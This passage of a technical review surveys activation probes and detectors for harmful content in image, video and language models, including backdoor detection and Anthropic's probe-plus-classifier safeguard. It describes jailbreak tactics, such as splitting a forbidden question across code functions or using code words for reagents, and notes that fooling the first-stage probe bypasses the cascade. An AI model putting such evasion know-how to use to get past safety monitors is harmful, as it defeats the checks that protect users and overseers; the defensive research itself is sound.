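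Two other methods try to predict early whether an image will lack an object the prompt asked for. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) combines the clean estimate with cross-attention maps and restarts with another seed if an object seems to be missing. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) found that in runs that later failed, the attention maps were already scattered and fragmented at step 5. Both methods probably pick up something about the particular picture, but a comparison across prompts has the same weakness as Wukong's comparison. Prompts that ask for many objects are likely to fail more often, so a detector could gain accuracy just by recognizing difficult prompts.

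### What a warning from the prompt is good for

A detector that relies mostly on the prompt can still be better than a text filter, because it measures how the generator responds to the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared sexual I2P prompts with adversarial versions from the Ring-A-Bell attack. On a t-SNE map, the encoded prompts formed two separate groups, but the predicted noise for the two kinds overlapped. The generator responded to both versions in much the same way, even though the attack had changed the text.

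Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, built a detector called CSTI on this response. At steps 5, 10 and 15, CSTI takes the hidden states that guidance already produces with the prompt and with an empty one, and subtracts the second from the first:

D = h(latent, prompt) − h(latent, empty)

The subtraction removes what the network would have computed without a prompt. It doesn't remove the picture entirely, because the prompt has already affected the latent by step 5. CSTI then reduces each channel of D to its mean and root mean square over all image regions, which discards the layout. A linear classifier, trained on 144 examples of one kind of harm and 256 harmless examples, turns these numbers into a score.

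The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each method caught at a 5% false-positive rate, averaged over nudity and violence. Latent Guard had the highest average of the three text filters tested.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 40.3% | 42.0% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Wukong | 84.2% | 80.0% | 77.6% | 76.2% |
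| IGD | 90.8% | 83.8% | 75.9% | 79.8% |
| CSTI | 94.9% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 95.8% |

The network's response to the prompt was far more useful here than the text filters, though CSTI had the advantage of being trained separately for each generator and each kind of harm. The test also favors detectors that read the prompt, because its labels describe the request. A detector would lose points for correctly letting through a harmful prompt whose image was going to be harmless.

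Li and colleagues chose this target to stop risky requests even when an attack fails, partly because failed attacks can still produce poor images. *SP-Guard* (2025) likewise uses early noise predictions to measure how risky a prompt is, then adjusts the strength of its safety guidance to match.

Users can also try again, so a warning about the prompt is useful even if the current image would have been harmless. In *No Safe Dose*, prompts with mixed results gave an unsafe image about a third of the time. A user who generates four images from such a prompt has about an 80% chance of getting at least one unsafe image. Because such a warning doesn't depend on the current run, an operator could average it over several random starting latents to make it more reliable.

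The cost is that people lose harmless images. InGuard's prompt classifier, for example, flagged 39% of the requests that led to safe ones.

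## Are harmful concepts confined to particular layers?

Harmful concepts do not seem to be confined to particular layers. In language models, probes can often detect a harmful request from early, middle or late layers, although probes on early layers tend to work less well. In image generators, the effect of a dangerous prompt can be visible throughout the network at the first denoising step. Layers differ more in the effect of changing them than in whether harm can be detected from them, and the best layer for detecting harm is not always the best for preventing it.

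### Reading a concept and causing it

A concept is readable at a layer if a probe trained on that layer's hidden states can predict it in new examples. To find which layers a concept is readable at, researchers train a separate probe on each layer and compare the scores.

A concept is causal at a layer if changing the hidden states there changes whether the concept appears in the output. Researchers test this by adding or removing a direction in the hidden states, or by skipping the layer, and then letting the model finish generating.

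A layer can pass the probing test and fail the skipping test, or the reverse. Suppose layer 10 of a language model detects that a request is about explosives and adds this information to the hidden state. Later layers add to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so probes on layers 11 to 40 may find the same information even if those layers don't use it. Skipping a layer can also change the answer when that layer has nothing to do with harm, because later layers may need its output to work properly.

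Everything a language model computes about a prompt follows from the prompt's tokens, so the input to the first layer already contains, in some form, all the information about the request. Later layers can only make that information easier for a simple classifier to find. A higher probe score at a deeper layer therefore doesn't mean that the network has gained information about the request.

### SIREN: combining all the layers

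Guard models, which are language models built to detect harmful text, usually classify text using the last layer. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Safety From Within* that this wastes information from earlier layers. Their detector, SIREN, uses all layers.

For each layer, SIREN averages the hidden states over all the tokens in a text. It then trains a linear probe on that average, with a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights toward zero. Jiao and colleagues call the numbers in the average that keep large weights "safety neurons". In each layer, SIREN takes the largest weights until they make up a set share of the total, usually between 60% and 90%.

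Each layer l also gets a weight of its own, based on the F1 score f_l that its probe achieves on validation data:

α_l = (f_l − f_min)/(f_max − f_min)

SIREN weights each layer by its score, from 0 for the worst layer to 1 for the best. If the scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.79, a layer that scored 0.76 would get a weight of 0.7. SIREN then multiplies each safety neuron's activation by its layer's weight, joins the results into one vector and passes it to a small neural network, which classifies the text as harmful or safe.

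On Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, linear probes trained on single layers did better in the middle layers than in the last one, peaking at an F1 of about 0.79. SIREN reached 0.867, but its final classifier is a small neural network, so some of the gain may come from the stronger classifier rather than from combining layers. Training the same network on one layer at a time would separate the two effects.

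Results from *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) suggest that the choice of classifier matters. Its probes read only the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and reached an F1 of 0.83 on the BeaverTails benchmark and 0.84 on Aegis 2.0. SIREN scored 0.838 and 0.829 with the same model, but the training data and scoring may differ, so this isn't a direct comparison. The last-layer probes also have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe would need only about 4,000 weights for a hidden state of this size.

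Other tests of SIREN also suggest that the information is widely spread. Giving every layer the same weight reduced the average F1 by only 1.3 points on the two smaller models tested. On Llama-3.2-1B, SIREN needed 571 of 32,706 neurons to reach an F1 of 0.840, compared with 0.857 using all of them. Harmful concepts may still extend beyond those 571 neurons, because when several neurons carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and discard the rest. Jiao and colleagues also selected the neurons by how well they predict harm, which doesn't show that the neurons cause it.

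The table compares SIREN with guard models that other developers fine-tuned from the same base models. The scores are average F1 over seven benchmarks.

| Base model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.817 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.857 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.770 |

SIREN had the advantage of training on examples from all seven benchmarks, which reflect each benchmark's definition of harm. A fairer test is Think, a set of reasoning traces that SIREN had not trained on. Its F1 on Think was still 11.2 points higher on average for the 8B models.

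SIREN also trains about 14 million parameters for Qwen3-4B, over 250 times fewer than the guard model's 4 billion. Training took six hours on one A100 graphics processor. However, SIREN still has to run all 4 billion parameters of the base model to produce the hidden states. An operator avoids that extra computation only if the base model is already serving users.

### How early in depth can a probe recognize a request?

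Studies disagree about how well probes on early layers detect harmful content. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) probed individual layers before the model began its answer and reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on both early and final layers, although results varied between models. *NeuroBreak* (2025) found that accuracy on harmful requests strengthened with jailbreak techniques rose from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones.

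The two sets of results are closer than they look. If harmful and harmless cases are equally common and their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, an accuracy of 76% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.84. The early-layer comparison is therefore roughly 0.84 against 0.9. The gap is larger in the later layers, where 93% accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) also describes harmful intent as emerging gradually. It measures how far hidden states extend along a "harm direction". For harmful prompts, the average rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while for harmless prompts it stayed within one standard deviation of zero. But hidden states tend to get longer with depth because each layer adds to them. If every hidden state doubled in length, the average for harmful prompts would double too, but harmful prompts would be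 no easier to distinguish from harmless ones.

Whether early layers are enough to detect harm probably depends on the requests. If harmful requests contain words that harmless ones don't, a probe can recognize them before the model has done much processing. If a request hides its purpose in a story, the model has to combine information from many tokens, which takes more layers. A probe on the token vectors that enter the first layer would show how much of the early signal comes from vocabulary alone.

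### Backdoors affect many blocks at the first step

In the U-Net of the older Stable Diffusion models, "down" blocks process the image at progressively lower resolution, a middle block works at the lowest resolution, and "up" blocks return the image to its original size. Wukong uses a hidden state near the end of this network, but other parts also contain useful information.

*NaviDet* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker builds into a model before releasing it. A secret trigger in the prompt makes the model produce something the attacker chose. For example, the word "kitty" might produce a picture of a hacker.

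NaviDet replaces one meaningful word of the prompt at a time with a blank token and runs only the first denoising step. For each word k, it computes

V_k = (change in the network's activations)/(change in the encoded prompt)

The change in activations is the average absolute difference in each layer, summed over all layers. NaviDet then divides the highest word score (V_k) by the average score, excluding the top quarter of scores from that average. If most words score about 1 and one scores 5, the result is about 5, which suggests that the word scoring 5 is a trigger.

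Across eight attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, NaviDet's AUROC averaged 0.963. It was weakest on a trigger that was a whole sentence (0.897) and on EvilEdit, which alters how the model responds to a phrase such as "beautiful cat" (0.855). A typical caption has six words to test, so the check takes about seven passes through the network, compared with 50 for a full image. NaviDet performed worse when Zhai and colleagues used later steps.

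They also tried the method with only some of the layers. The table shows the AUROC for three attacks.

| Layers used | Villan, two-token trigger | BadT2I, one-token trigger | EvilEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down blocks | 0.999 | 0.759 | 0.883 |
| Middle block | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.763 |
| Up blocks | 0.999 | 0.967 | 0.845 |
| All layers | 0.999 | 0.970 | 0.855 |

The down blocks gave the worst result for BadT2I but the best for EvilEdit. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore has good reason to use all the layers.

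NaviDet detects a word with an unusually large effect, whether or not that effect is harmful. Some of the backdoors in the test only replaced one animal with another. Like NDM at step 1, NaviDet responds to the prompt rather than to a partly formed image.

Zhai and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the first step works so well. It limits how much the predicted noise can differ between two prompts, and the limit shrinks exponentially as the noise level falls. However, the limit is useful only if no prompt makes any image nearly certain or nearly impossible. A successful backdoor does that, so the theorem may be of little use in the case that matters most here.

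*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) presents a later method that learns how ordinary runs change from one step to the next and flags prompts whose runs depart from that pattern. Its results suggest that backdoors also affect how a run develops after the first step.

### Which blocks contain the layout?

*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Guo, Wei and Jing, 2026) presents a method that, like Keystone, aims to abandon poor images early. Guo, Wei and Jing plotted the hidden states of Stable Diffusion 2 and found a clear outline of the scene in several middle and late blocks while the latent was still noisy. The third up block was especially stable.

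Guo and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on hidden states from this block to predict the scores that rating models would give the finished image. After 20% of the steps, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.99 with ImageReward's scores. A rank correlation across many prompts could partly reflect which prompts are difficult, but the classifier also distinguished between images from the same prompt. Using it to choose the best of five such images raised the average ImageReward score from 0.49 to 1.59.

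The supplement to *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* examines earlier steps on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The correlation with ImageReward was 0.29 after 5% of the steps, 0.78 after 10% and 0.92 after 15%. The low values may be partly due to the training examples, which came from between 20% and 60% of the run.

The supplement also compares hidden states with previews. BLIP-ITM, a model that scores how well an image matches its prompt, rated the clean estimate decoded after 20% of the steps. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.52 with the final score, while the classifier trained on hidden states reached 0.98. The gap may arise because ordinary image raters are bad at judging unfinished pictures, as the tests of FlowGuard and Keystone also suggest.

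Stable layouts appear in more than one block. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the main objects quickly appeared in blocks 8 and 12, while the classifier worked well using block 20. *Diffusion Probe* found that cross-attention maps from early steps could also predict image quality, with an AUROC above 0.9. Neither study tested harmful content, but a classifier that can recognize a scene's layout early might also recognize some violent or sexual scenes.

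### Can a detector catch harm before it spreads?

A language model's first layer receives every token of the request, and each later layer builds on the result. In Stable Diffusion, cross-attention passes the encoded prompt directly to blocks throughout the U-Net. The idea of catching harm "before it spreads" therefore fits neither kind of model well, because it suggests that a harmful concept starts in one layer and reaches the others later.

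When the harm lies in a combination of harmless words, the harmful concept is closer to being spread across layers. A simple probe may not recognize it until several layers have combined the words. But as with Wukong, detecting it at the earliest possible layer would save the operator almost no time.

Harmful content spreads from one token or denoising step to the next. Stopping a run can prevent this, whichever layer the detector found the content in.

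### Skipping layers in a language model

A model can fail to refuse a request even when a probe can detect that the request is harmful. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied systems that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. One of them, FlexiDepth, skips layers only in the second half of the 32-layer model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On a set of harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark, it gave harmful answers 41.67% of the time, compared with 8.33% for the full model.

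FlexiDepth leaves the first 16 layers in place, and Li and Harris found that harmful intent was already readable in intermediate layers. The shortened model therefore probably still contained this information but was less likely to turn it into a refusal. It also refused fewer harmless WildJailbreak requests, 5.47% instead of 21.88%, which suggests that skipping layers weakened refusals in general. However, refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 4.4% to 12%.

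When Li and Harris restored one skipped layer at a time, some layers made harmful answers less common and others made them more common. Restoring layers while the model read the prompt reduced harmful answers more consistently than restoring them while it wrote the answer.

SafeDepth was trained with these tests to learn which layers to skip. When the system gives a harmful answer, the training program changes which layers run, generates the whole answer again and keeps the changes that make the answer safe. This reduced the share of harmful answers on WildJailbreak to 30.21%, still far above the full model's 8.33%.

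The gap between recognizing and refusing is useful for detection because a probe on a middle layer can flag a request that the model is about to answer. The probe will also flag requests that the model would have refused anyway.

### Steering video models from the middle

*Pulling The REINS* (Kundu, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compares reading harmful concepts from a video generator's hidden states with changing those states to affect the output. Its method, REINS, steers diffusion transformers away from unsafe content by changing the hidden states at one layer.

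To find a direction for each layer, Kundu and colleagues generated 500 videos from risky prompts and had a classifier label each one safe or unsafe. They averaged the hidden states over all positions in the video and over the first half of the denoising steps. Then they used supervised principal component analysis, which looks for the direction most strongly related to the labels. With only two labels, the algebra reduces to the difference between two averages:

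δ_l ∝ (mean hidden state of safe videos) − (mean hidden state of unsafe videos)

The method also scores each layer for how much safety information it contains. For a given set of videos, this score is proportional to the squared distance between the two averages. Kundu and colleagues found that the score rose steadily with depth. But like the measurements in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, the score also grows with the size of the hidden states, so the rise doesn't prove that the two groups become easier to separate.

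During the first half of generation, REINS adds the direction to the hidden states at every position:

h_new = h + λ·δ

Here λ sets the strength. REINS then rescales the result so that each channel keeps its original overall size, which prevents problems such as color shifts. Across nine video models, REINS raised the average share of safe videos from 51% to 74% on the SafeSora benchmark and from 25% to 46% on SafeWatch-Bench. Some videos were still unsafe, so the direction influences harm but does not fully control it.

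Steering worked best about halfway through the network. It had little effect in early layers. In late layers it made every video count as safe, but only because the videos were no longer coherent. Kundu and colleagues therefore consider only layers where steering keeps visual and motion quality close to the original, and choose the one with the highest share of safe videos.

They explain the result as a trade-off. Early layers don't yet contain a clear safety signal, while changes to late layers have too few layers after them to take effect. The explanation for late layers seems incomplete, because a change at one denoising step also affects every later step, each of which runs the whole network again. Late hidden states are also close to the final noise prediction, so adding the same vector at every position may damage the picture directly.

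REINS used the middle layer in all nine models, for example layer 15 of 30 and layer 24 of 48. This is weaker evidence than nine separate searches, because Kundu and colleagues started from the middle by default and searched further only where necessary. They also compared layers using the same λ, although the best value ranged from 3 to 410 between models. Some layers might have worked better at a different strength.

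Steering the noisy latent instead of a hidden state did not make videos safer. On the video model Wan2.1-1.3B, the share of safe videos fell from 52% to 49%, compared with 72% for REINS. Weak changes to the latent had no visible effect, and strong ones reduced the video to noise or a single color. SafeRedir's classifier had similar trouble with the noisy latents of images.

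## How does a probe read a language model while it writes?

A probe can score a language model's hidden state after each token, and a program can combine those scores into a running assessment of the text so far. Scoring takes almost no computation. Training the probe is harder, because it must score every token, while a label usually covers a whole exchange (the user's request and the model's answer). Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both run such probes on real traffic.

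### One label for a whole exchange

Suppose a model writes 400 harmless tokens about pesticides and then 50 tokens of instructions for making a nerve agent. The exchange is labeled "harmful", but the label doesn't identify which tokens are responsible. If the training program gives every token that label, it treats the 400 harmless tokens as examples of harm.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two exchanges that begin with the same harmless text, only one of which later turns harmful. A hidden state depends only on the text so far, so the hidden states in the shared opening are identical. They are labeled 1 in the exchange that turns harmful and 0 in the other, so ordinary training pushes the probe toward a probability of 0.5 for the whole opening, although it contains nothing harmful.

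A score of 0.5 would be a correct forecast if half of all exchanges with that opening turned harmful. But an operator who blocked at that score would also block the harmless half. Developers therefore have to choose whether to train the probe to forecast harm or to recognize it once it has begun.

### Combining the token scores

Let z_t = w·h_t + b be the probe's score for token t before the sigmoid, so that a positive score points to harm. There are several ways to turn the scores of T tokens into one score for the text:

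maximum: z = max_t z_t

mean: z = (1/T)·Σ_t z_t

softmax weighting: z = Σ_t a_t·z_t, where a_t = exp(z_t)/Σ_s exp(z_s)

A probe might score the five tokens of a harmless chemistry text −3, −2, 4, −3 and −2. The 4 might come from the name of a poison in a safety lecture. The tokens of a harmful text might score 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2. In a third text of 1,000 tokens, 980 might score −2 each, while the 20 tokens of a harmful passage score 3 each.

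| Rule | Harmless chemistry text | Short harmful text | Long text with a harmful passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Softmax weighting | 3.96 | 1.80 | 1.76 |
| Mean | −1.2 | 1.6 | −1.9 |
| Highest mean of three tokens in a row | −0.33 | 1.67 | 3 |

The maximum ranks the harmless text above both harmful ones. Softmax weighting does the same, because it gives over 99% of the weight to the single token that scored 4. The mean ranks the two short texts correctly but puts the long harmful text below the harmless one, because 980 ordinary tokens pull its average down. A rolling mean over three tokens ranks all three correctly, but it would also fail if the poison's name took up three tokens and each scored 4.

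The best rule depends on the texts. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on layer 31 of the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as those about medical problems. On six other datasets, the mean, softmax weighting and a learned weighting called attention pooling did best, with only small differences between them. Scoring the last token alone did consistently badly. The maximum and the rolling mean came close to the top three on only one dataset, perhaps because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

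Attention pooling uses the same weighted sum as softmax weighting but computes the weights from a separate score, m_t = u·h_t + c:

a_t = exp(m_t)/Σ_s exp(m_s)

Training fits u and c along with the probe. A token can then score high for harm but receive little weight, which softmax weighting doesn't allow. The program can keep running totals of the weights and the weighted scores, so it doesn't have to go back over the whole text after each new token.

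The best probe in McKenzie and colleagues' study caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the best language model caught 55%. Neither would be enough on its own. But the probe needs only about a millionth of the computation of a medium-sized language model, so McKenzie and colleagues propose using it as a first filter.

Long inputs cause trouble for attention pooling as well. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that attention pooling raised too many false alarms on long texts. They replaced the weighted average with a maximum. One version, MultiMax, learns several scoring directions v_1 to v_H and adds up the highest score along each:

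z = Σ_h max_t v_h·y_t

Here y_t is the hidden state after a small neural network has processed it. Another version takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It had an error rate comparable to that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much. Kramár and colleagues tested these probes on users' requests and left model outputs for future work.

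### Anthropic's study of cheap monitors

Cunningham and colleagues (2025), who studied monitoring that needs little compute, also applied their detectors only to the prompt. They trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. The harmful test examples included about 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier safeguard, either for pay or as volunteers.

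 All of these prompts had drawn a harmful answer from the model, at least in the judgement of an automatic classifier.

The study compared three kinds of probe, one of which averages the hidden states over the whole prompt and scores the average. For a linear probe, this gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores, so a probe trained on averages can also score single tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to draw heatmaps that show which words raised the score.

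The second kind trains in the same way but combines the token scores with an exponential moving average (EMA):

EMA_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·EMA_{t−1}

Here s_t is the token's score after the sigmoid, α is 0.5, and the average starts at 0. The final score is the highest value the average reaches. On the five-token texts above, the harmless one scores 0.53 and the harmful one 0.81, so they are ranked correctly. But with α at 0.5, earlier tokens quickly lose their influence on the average. If the poison's name were three tokens instead of one, the harmless text would score 0.87.

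The third kind appends a question to the prompt about whether the dialogue contains information that enables biological harm, then reads the hidden state at the question's last token. This works for a finished prompt, but in streaming detection the program would have to append the question again at every check.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probes with separate classifiers of various sizes. The averaging probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which adds about 0.6% to the compute needed to run the main model. The EMA and question probes performed between classifiers that add 2% and 9%. Retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier adds an estimated 4%, and it did slightly better than a separate classifier that adds 25%. The compute estimates for the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential.

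The averaging probe's poor result seems to conflict with McKenzie and colleagues' finding that an averaging probe was among the best. The results probably differ because dangerous content can be a tiny part of a long prompt, as in the 1,000-token example, whereas the high-stakes conversations were short and usually high-stakes throughout.

A cheap detector can also decide which prompts a more expensive one should read. If the first stage costs c_1, the second costs c_2, and a share f of harmless prompts goes on to the second, the total is

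cost = c_1 + f·c_2

An EMA probe that uses 0.1% of the main model's compute, followed by a full-size classifier on 5% of prompts, would use about 5.1% of the main model's compute in total. In the study, such pairs used less than a tenth of the compute of the full-size classifier alone, without a significant loss in accuracy. Some pairs were slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone, because the two stages made different mistakes. However, the test prompts came from attacks on other safeguards. If an attacker targeted the probe and got a low score from it, the prompt would never reach the full-size classifier.

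### Training on the most suspicious stretch

*Constitutional Classifiers++* extends this work to the model's answers. Its probe gives a score at every token of the exchange, but each training label applies to a whole exchange rather than to a single token. Two changes to training deal with this problem.

The first change is smoothing. During training, each score is replaced by the mean of the latest 16:

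z̄_t = (1/16)·(z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15})

If a probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, one token that scores 4 after fifteen that score −2.5 gives about −2.1, well below the level for an alarm. Once the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average, because it needs to store only one number between tokens.

The second change concerns the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a label y, the cross-entropy loss at one position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues weight these losses by the scores themselves:

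loss = Σ_t a_t·CE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where a_t = exp(z̄_t)/Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

This resembles softmax pooling, but it keeps a separate prediction for every position and uses the weights to set how much each error counts. Softmax pooling combines the scores into one prediction for the text. The table shows the effect on two invented exchanges with 100 positions each.

| Exchange | Smoothed scores | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
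|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −4 at 90 positions, 3 at 10 | 3.62 | 0.08 |
| Harmless | −4 at 99 positions, 3 at 1 | 0.05 | 2.80 |

In the harmful exchange, the probe gives low scores to the harmless opening and high scores to the harmful part, which is what an operator wants. Equal weights would heavily penalize the low scores on the opening. In the harmless exchange, the probe raises one false alarm. Equal weights would barely penalize it, but in streaming detection a single alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

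This loss trains the probe to recognize harmful content more than to predict it, because low scores on an ambiguous opening add almost nothing to the loss. The probe can still react before harmful content appears if the request itself is plainly harmful.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained the probe on hidden states from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and about 1.4% of the attacks got through. Using fewer layers gave worse results, which is consistent with what Jiao and colleagues found with SIREN. Smoothing and softmax weighting each helped, and combining them worked best.

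The probe nearly matched a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat another about a third the size, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers. For a model with 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

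### From a probe to a complete safeguard

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, checked the request and the answer separately. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computation.

Attackers found ways around the separate checks. Some split a forbidden question across the functions of a program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless when read without the request. These attacks also made the model less capable: two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

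Cunningham, Wei and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request as the model writes. It was harder to break but used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which they later replaced with the probe. A probe suits this role because the hidden states for the answer already depend on the request.

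In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Combining them helps because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
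|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Most of the last drop in compute comes from removing the small classifier. If running the large classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the small one takes about a third of a unit and passed on about 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.43. The probe takes almost no compute and passed on 5.5%, for a total of 0.055, about an eighth as much. Anthropic puts the overhead of the final system at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

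The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores real traffic without acting on the results. The system flagged 0.05% of all queries, or about one in 110 of those the probe sent on for further checking. Anthropic describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. The two rates are close if nearly all traffic is harmless, and any flagged queries that were truly harmful would lower the false-positive rate.

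Anthropic also describes the result as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' refusal rate of 0.38%. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the researchers' own version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Measured against that version, the drop is about 32%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one, and the figures also come from different periods.

### What the attackers found

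The red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $35,000. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In an estimated 1,736 hours against the final system, the red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions in that much detail.

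The probe system had the lowest rate of the four systems, at 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, the original design's rate would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average over that many attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, the chance of one or none is close to one half. The tests therefore give moderate evidence that the probe system is harder to break than the original design, and hardly any that it is harder to break than the cascade it replaced, though it clearly needs less computation than the cascade.

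The bounty program can also miss attacks. Its participants found no attack that got a model guarded by the two-classifier cascade to answer all eight questions in similar detail to an unguarded model. But experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count an attack in their 7,000-exchange test as stopped if the alarm goes off at any point. They don't separate alarms raised by the request from alarms raised by the answer, so these results don't show how much the probe gains from reading the answer.

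### Requiring more than one suspicious passage

The softmax-weighted loss has its own weakness, because it may train the probe to flag dangerous-sounding terms that biologists and chemists also use for harmless purposes. In a harmful exchange, the loss becomes small as soon as the probe is confident that one stretch of text is harmful, and a stretch full of such terms may be enough.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, a team that includes Anthropic researchers, changed the training to discourage this. They keep the 16-token smoothing but average the K highest smoothed scores:

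z = (1/K)·(sum of the K highest z̄_t)

The main tests use K = 8, but K = 3 without smoothing makes a simpler example. The harmless five-token text then scores (4 − 2 − 2)/3 = 0 and the harmful one scores 2, so the harmful text correctly ranks higher. The long text with a harmful passage scores 3.

They also add a penalty for uneven scores, which applies only to harmless exchanges:

loss = CE(y, σ(z)) + 0.01·(1 − y)·V

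V is the variance of the smoothed scores, with more weight on the suspicious positions. This penalty discourages isolated spikes in harmless text. Applying it to harmful exchanges too made detection worse, probably because harmful passages can be scattered through otherwise ordinary text.

The eight windows being averaged may overlap, so they may not be separate pieces of evidence. Each window starts one token after the previous one, so a token belongs to up to 16 windows, and eight neighboring windows cover only 23 tokens. One token with a very high score could raise all eight. The method favors a sustained rise in scores over a brief one, but it doesn't require suspicious passages in different parts of the text.

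He and colleagues report a 35.55% improvement in the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with the probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They don't say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points, but it is probably in percentage points because they report another gain that way. Log-space AUROC, which emphasizes low false-positive rates, rose from 65.35% to 82.15%, and they report the gain as 16.80%, whereas the relative gain would be 25.7%. If the 35.55% is also in percentage points, the older probe caught at most 64% of harmful exchanges at that false-positive rate.

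Both gains are for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over two biology test sets. One set, RT&WC, combines the red-team attacks with ordinary WildChat conversations. The other, Bio-Conv, contains only conversations about biology, some of which violate Anthropic's policy. The table shows log-space AUROC on each set for two other models. Guessing would score about 0.02 on this measure. The older probe's Bio-Conv figures are calculated from the averages in the paper.

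| Model | Older probe, RT&WC | New probe, RT&WC | Older probe, Bio-Conv | New probe, Bio-Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.867 | 0.941 | 0.351 | 0.669 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.469 | 0.740 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from Bio-Conv, where a probe can no longer tell harmful text from harmless text by topic. The rolling-window probe of Kramár and colleagues, retrained for this comparison, shows an even stronger contrast between the two test sets, scoring 0.934 on RT&WC and 0.196 on Bio-Conv with Llama. A keyword detector can therefore look excellent on a test that pairs attacks with everyday chat, much as it can for image generators on a test that pairs I2P prompts with photo captions.

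The new method helped less elsewhere. On chemical weapons, the paper's breakdown of the method shows gains of 1.7 to 2.8 points over the older probe, though its main text lists gains of up to 7.9. On the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues, simpler pooling rules often worked better. Those conversations average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons exchanges, so evidence has less text to build up in.

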